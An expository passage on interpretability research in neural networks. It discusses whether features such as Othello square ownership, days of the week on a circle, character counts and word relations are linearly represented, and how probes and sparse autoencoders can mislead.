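Ownership, the linearly encoded quantity, should thus be the more useful one to later layers, which fits the idea that h is linear in the targets of its readers. The probes do not show that later layers use ownership, however. Testing that requires editing ownership in the hidden vector and checking that the predicted moves change to match the edited board. The argument also rests on one extra neuron per pattern, so it explains a preference for ownership but does not show that the network could not have used color.

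### Days on a circle and counts on a curve

Lee and colleagues list the days of the week and the months of the year among the counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues found that their representations lie on circles in the middle layers of GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B. Whether this code is nonlinear depends on what counts as the feature.

Suppose the seven days lie at equal distances on a circle with radius 1. If the feature is the number of the day, from 0 to 6, the code is not linear. The best weighted sum of the two coordinates explains only 66 percent of the variance in that number, because the last day lies right next to the first. If there are seven yes-or-no features, one for each day, then h is the direction of whichever day is active, and the code is a linear representation with seven features in two dimensions. It resembles the pentagon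 in the toy model. The dot product of h with a day's own direction is 1, and for the neighboring days it is 0.62, so the reader

ReLU((u·h − 0.62)/0.38),

where u is the direction of the day, is close to 1 for that day and 0 for all the others.

A circle is also convenient for calculating with days. Moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, and each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. With days numbered from 0 to 6, the same step has to wrap around at the end of the week, which no weighted sum can do. If later layers compute "two days after Friday", they need the circle's two coordinates, and h is linear in those. Adding a variable number of days is harder because it requires multiplying coordinates.

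In a related case, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that had to decide where to break lines of fixed-width text. They found that it stores the number of characters in the current line on a curve that bends through several dimensions. If the counts lay on a straight line, which is usually considered the natural linear code for a count, no single neuron could respond to a count of 40 without also responding to all larger or all smaller counts. The middle value in the three-value example has the same problem. If we bend that example's line so that −1, 0 and 1 go to (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the second coordinate is the middle-value feature.

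Linear reading can therefore favor a curved code for a number. A straight line is enough if later layers use only the size of the count, but if they have to respond to particular counts, their targets are yes-or-no functions of the count, and a code that is linear in those targets has to bend. With 100 counts evenly spaced on a circle, neighboring directions have a dot product of 0.998, so a reader would have to distinguish 1 from 0.998. A curve that winds through more dimensions can separate neighbors more clearly.

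Gurnee and colleagues describe later steps that fit this reading. The model compares the count with the line width to estimate the remaining space, then arranges this estimate and the next word's length so that a flat boundary separates "break the line" from "continue". The final decision is linear, but it operates on the remaining space and the word's length rather than the original count.

### Frequent and rare relations

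The evidence on relations between words concerns a different kind of linearity. For a relation such as "the capital of", researchers look for a single map

h_object = W h_subject + b

that turns the hidden vector of any country in a middle layer into the vector for its capital in the last layer. Lee and colleagues report that Hernandez and colleagues found such maps for some relations, such as country and capital, but not for others, such as company and chief executive, although the models had learned both well. Merullo and colleagues later found that the map tends to exist for relations whose subjects and objects appear together often in the training data. They studied GPT-J and OLMo 7B.

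This is hard to explain by how layers read their input, because both kinds of relation pass through the same layers with the same weighted sums. Some other factor must account for the difference. It may be frequency, since a frequent relation gives gradient descent more examples and so perhaps more time to find a regular solution. But Lee and colleagues note that the evidence is a correlation and that other causes remain possible.

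The model can answer questions about some relations that have no linear map, such as the one from a company to its chief executive. It may look up each company separately or build the answer over several nonlinear layers, and both would mean that later layers use information that no single linear map makes available. But the map spans all the layers from the middle of the network to the end, so its failure does not show that any one of these layers has to read a nonlinear code. Each step could read a feature linearly and the whole path could still be nonlinear, because every layer applies an activation function between its weighted sums.

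### Choosing the features after the fact

The switch from color to ownership in Othello, and from the number of the day to seven separate days, raises the suspicion that one can make any code linear by choosing the features to suit it. This is true. Take any network and any finite list of different inputs, and let feature i be "this is input i". Exactly one feature is active at a time, so

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … ,

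where W_i is the hidden vector for input i. The code is a linear representation whatever the network does. The coordinates of h would also work as features. A researcher who is free to choose the features after looking at the hidden vectors cannot find a nonlinear code.

Lee and colleagues object to the weak form of the hypothesis, which claims only that networks represent *some* features as directions, because its defenders can say that any nonlinear feature was not one of those features. They propose that every claim should specify the loss and tolerance of the readout, as well as the model, the layer, the distribution of inputs, the feature as a function of the input, and whether the claim is that the feature can be decoded or that the network uses it.

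Fixing these choices beforehand prevents most later attempts to rescue a claim of linearity, but the proposed definition tests linear accessibility, since it requires only that a weighted sum return the feature. To test whether the code itself is linear, one must also fix which combinations of features to compare. For example, one can measure how h changes when feature 1 switches on while feature 2 is off, and predict the same change for inputs where feature 2 is on. The one-neuron-per-cluster code fails this test although its readouts are perfect. The test cannot be applied to the days of the week, because two days are never active together, so calling their circle a linear code conveys very little.

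The test also needs inputs that were not used to fit the readout. By Cover's formula, readers without biases can produce half of all yes-or-no labelings of 2m inputs in m dimensions, if the inputs are in general position. In a layer with 64 dimensions, such a probe fitted to 128 inputs therefore has an even chance of matching random labels perfectly. The best of the experiments above avoid this problem by fitting the readout in one region and testing it in another. Johnston and Fusi, like Vafidis and colleagues, also knew their variables before training, so their results do not depend on choosing variables afterwards.

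Methods that search for features automatically do not remove the problem. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. These networks approximate each hidden vector as a constant plus a sum of a few fixed directions, each scaled by an activation, so every feature they find has a direction by construction, and the linear encoder in the toy model has the same limitation. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Its reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance, and the unexplained part may include structure that does not fit the assumed form. If a feature lay along a curve or a circle, a sparse autoencoder would probably return many separate directions, one for each stretch.

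Good scores alone are also weak evidence here. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values did almost as well on several common evaluations as fully trained ones. They rank evidence from an intervention above a successful probe because a network may not use everything a probe can decode, which is also why Lee and colleagues separate use from decodability. When Templeton and colleagues intervened on a feature's activation, the model's output changed in ways that matched the feature's description. This is evidence that later layers respond to these directions, but not that the layer contains nothing else.

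A test of the accessibility argument must also define the features without mentioning the readers. If a quantity counts as a feature only when a later weighted sum returns it, features are linearly accessible by definition, as in Saurez, Lee and Har's theorem about communicable features. In Othello, the rules of the game provide an independent definition. They give a reason to choose ownership over color before fitting a probe, because ownership determines which moves are legal.

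They also suggest training a second Othello network to predict the next move and, through 64 additional linear outputs, report the color of the piece on every square. Because the additional targets are linear in color, color should almost necessarily become readable in the last layer. The middle layers would be more informative, since the network could keep storing ownership there and convert it to color shortly before the output. If probes for color improved there too, compared with a network trained on moves alone, that would be evidence that linear readers at the output influence codes many layers earlier.
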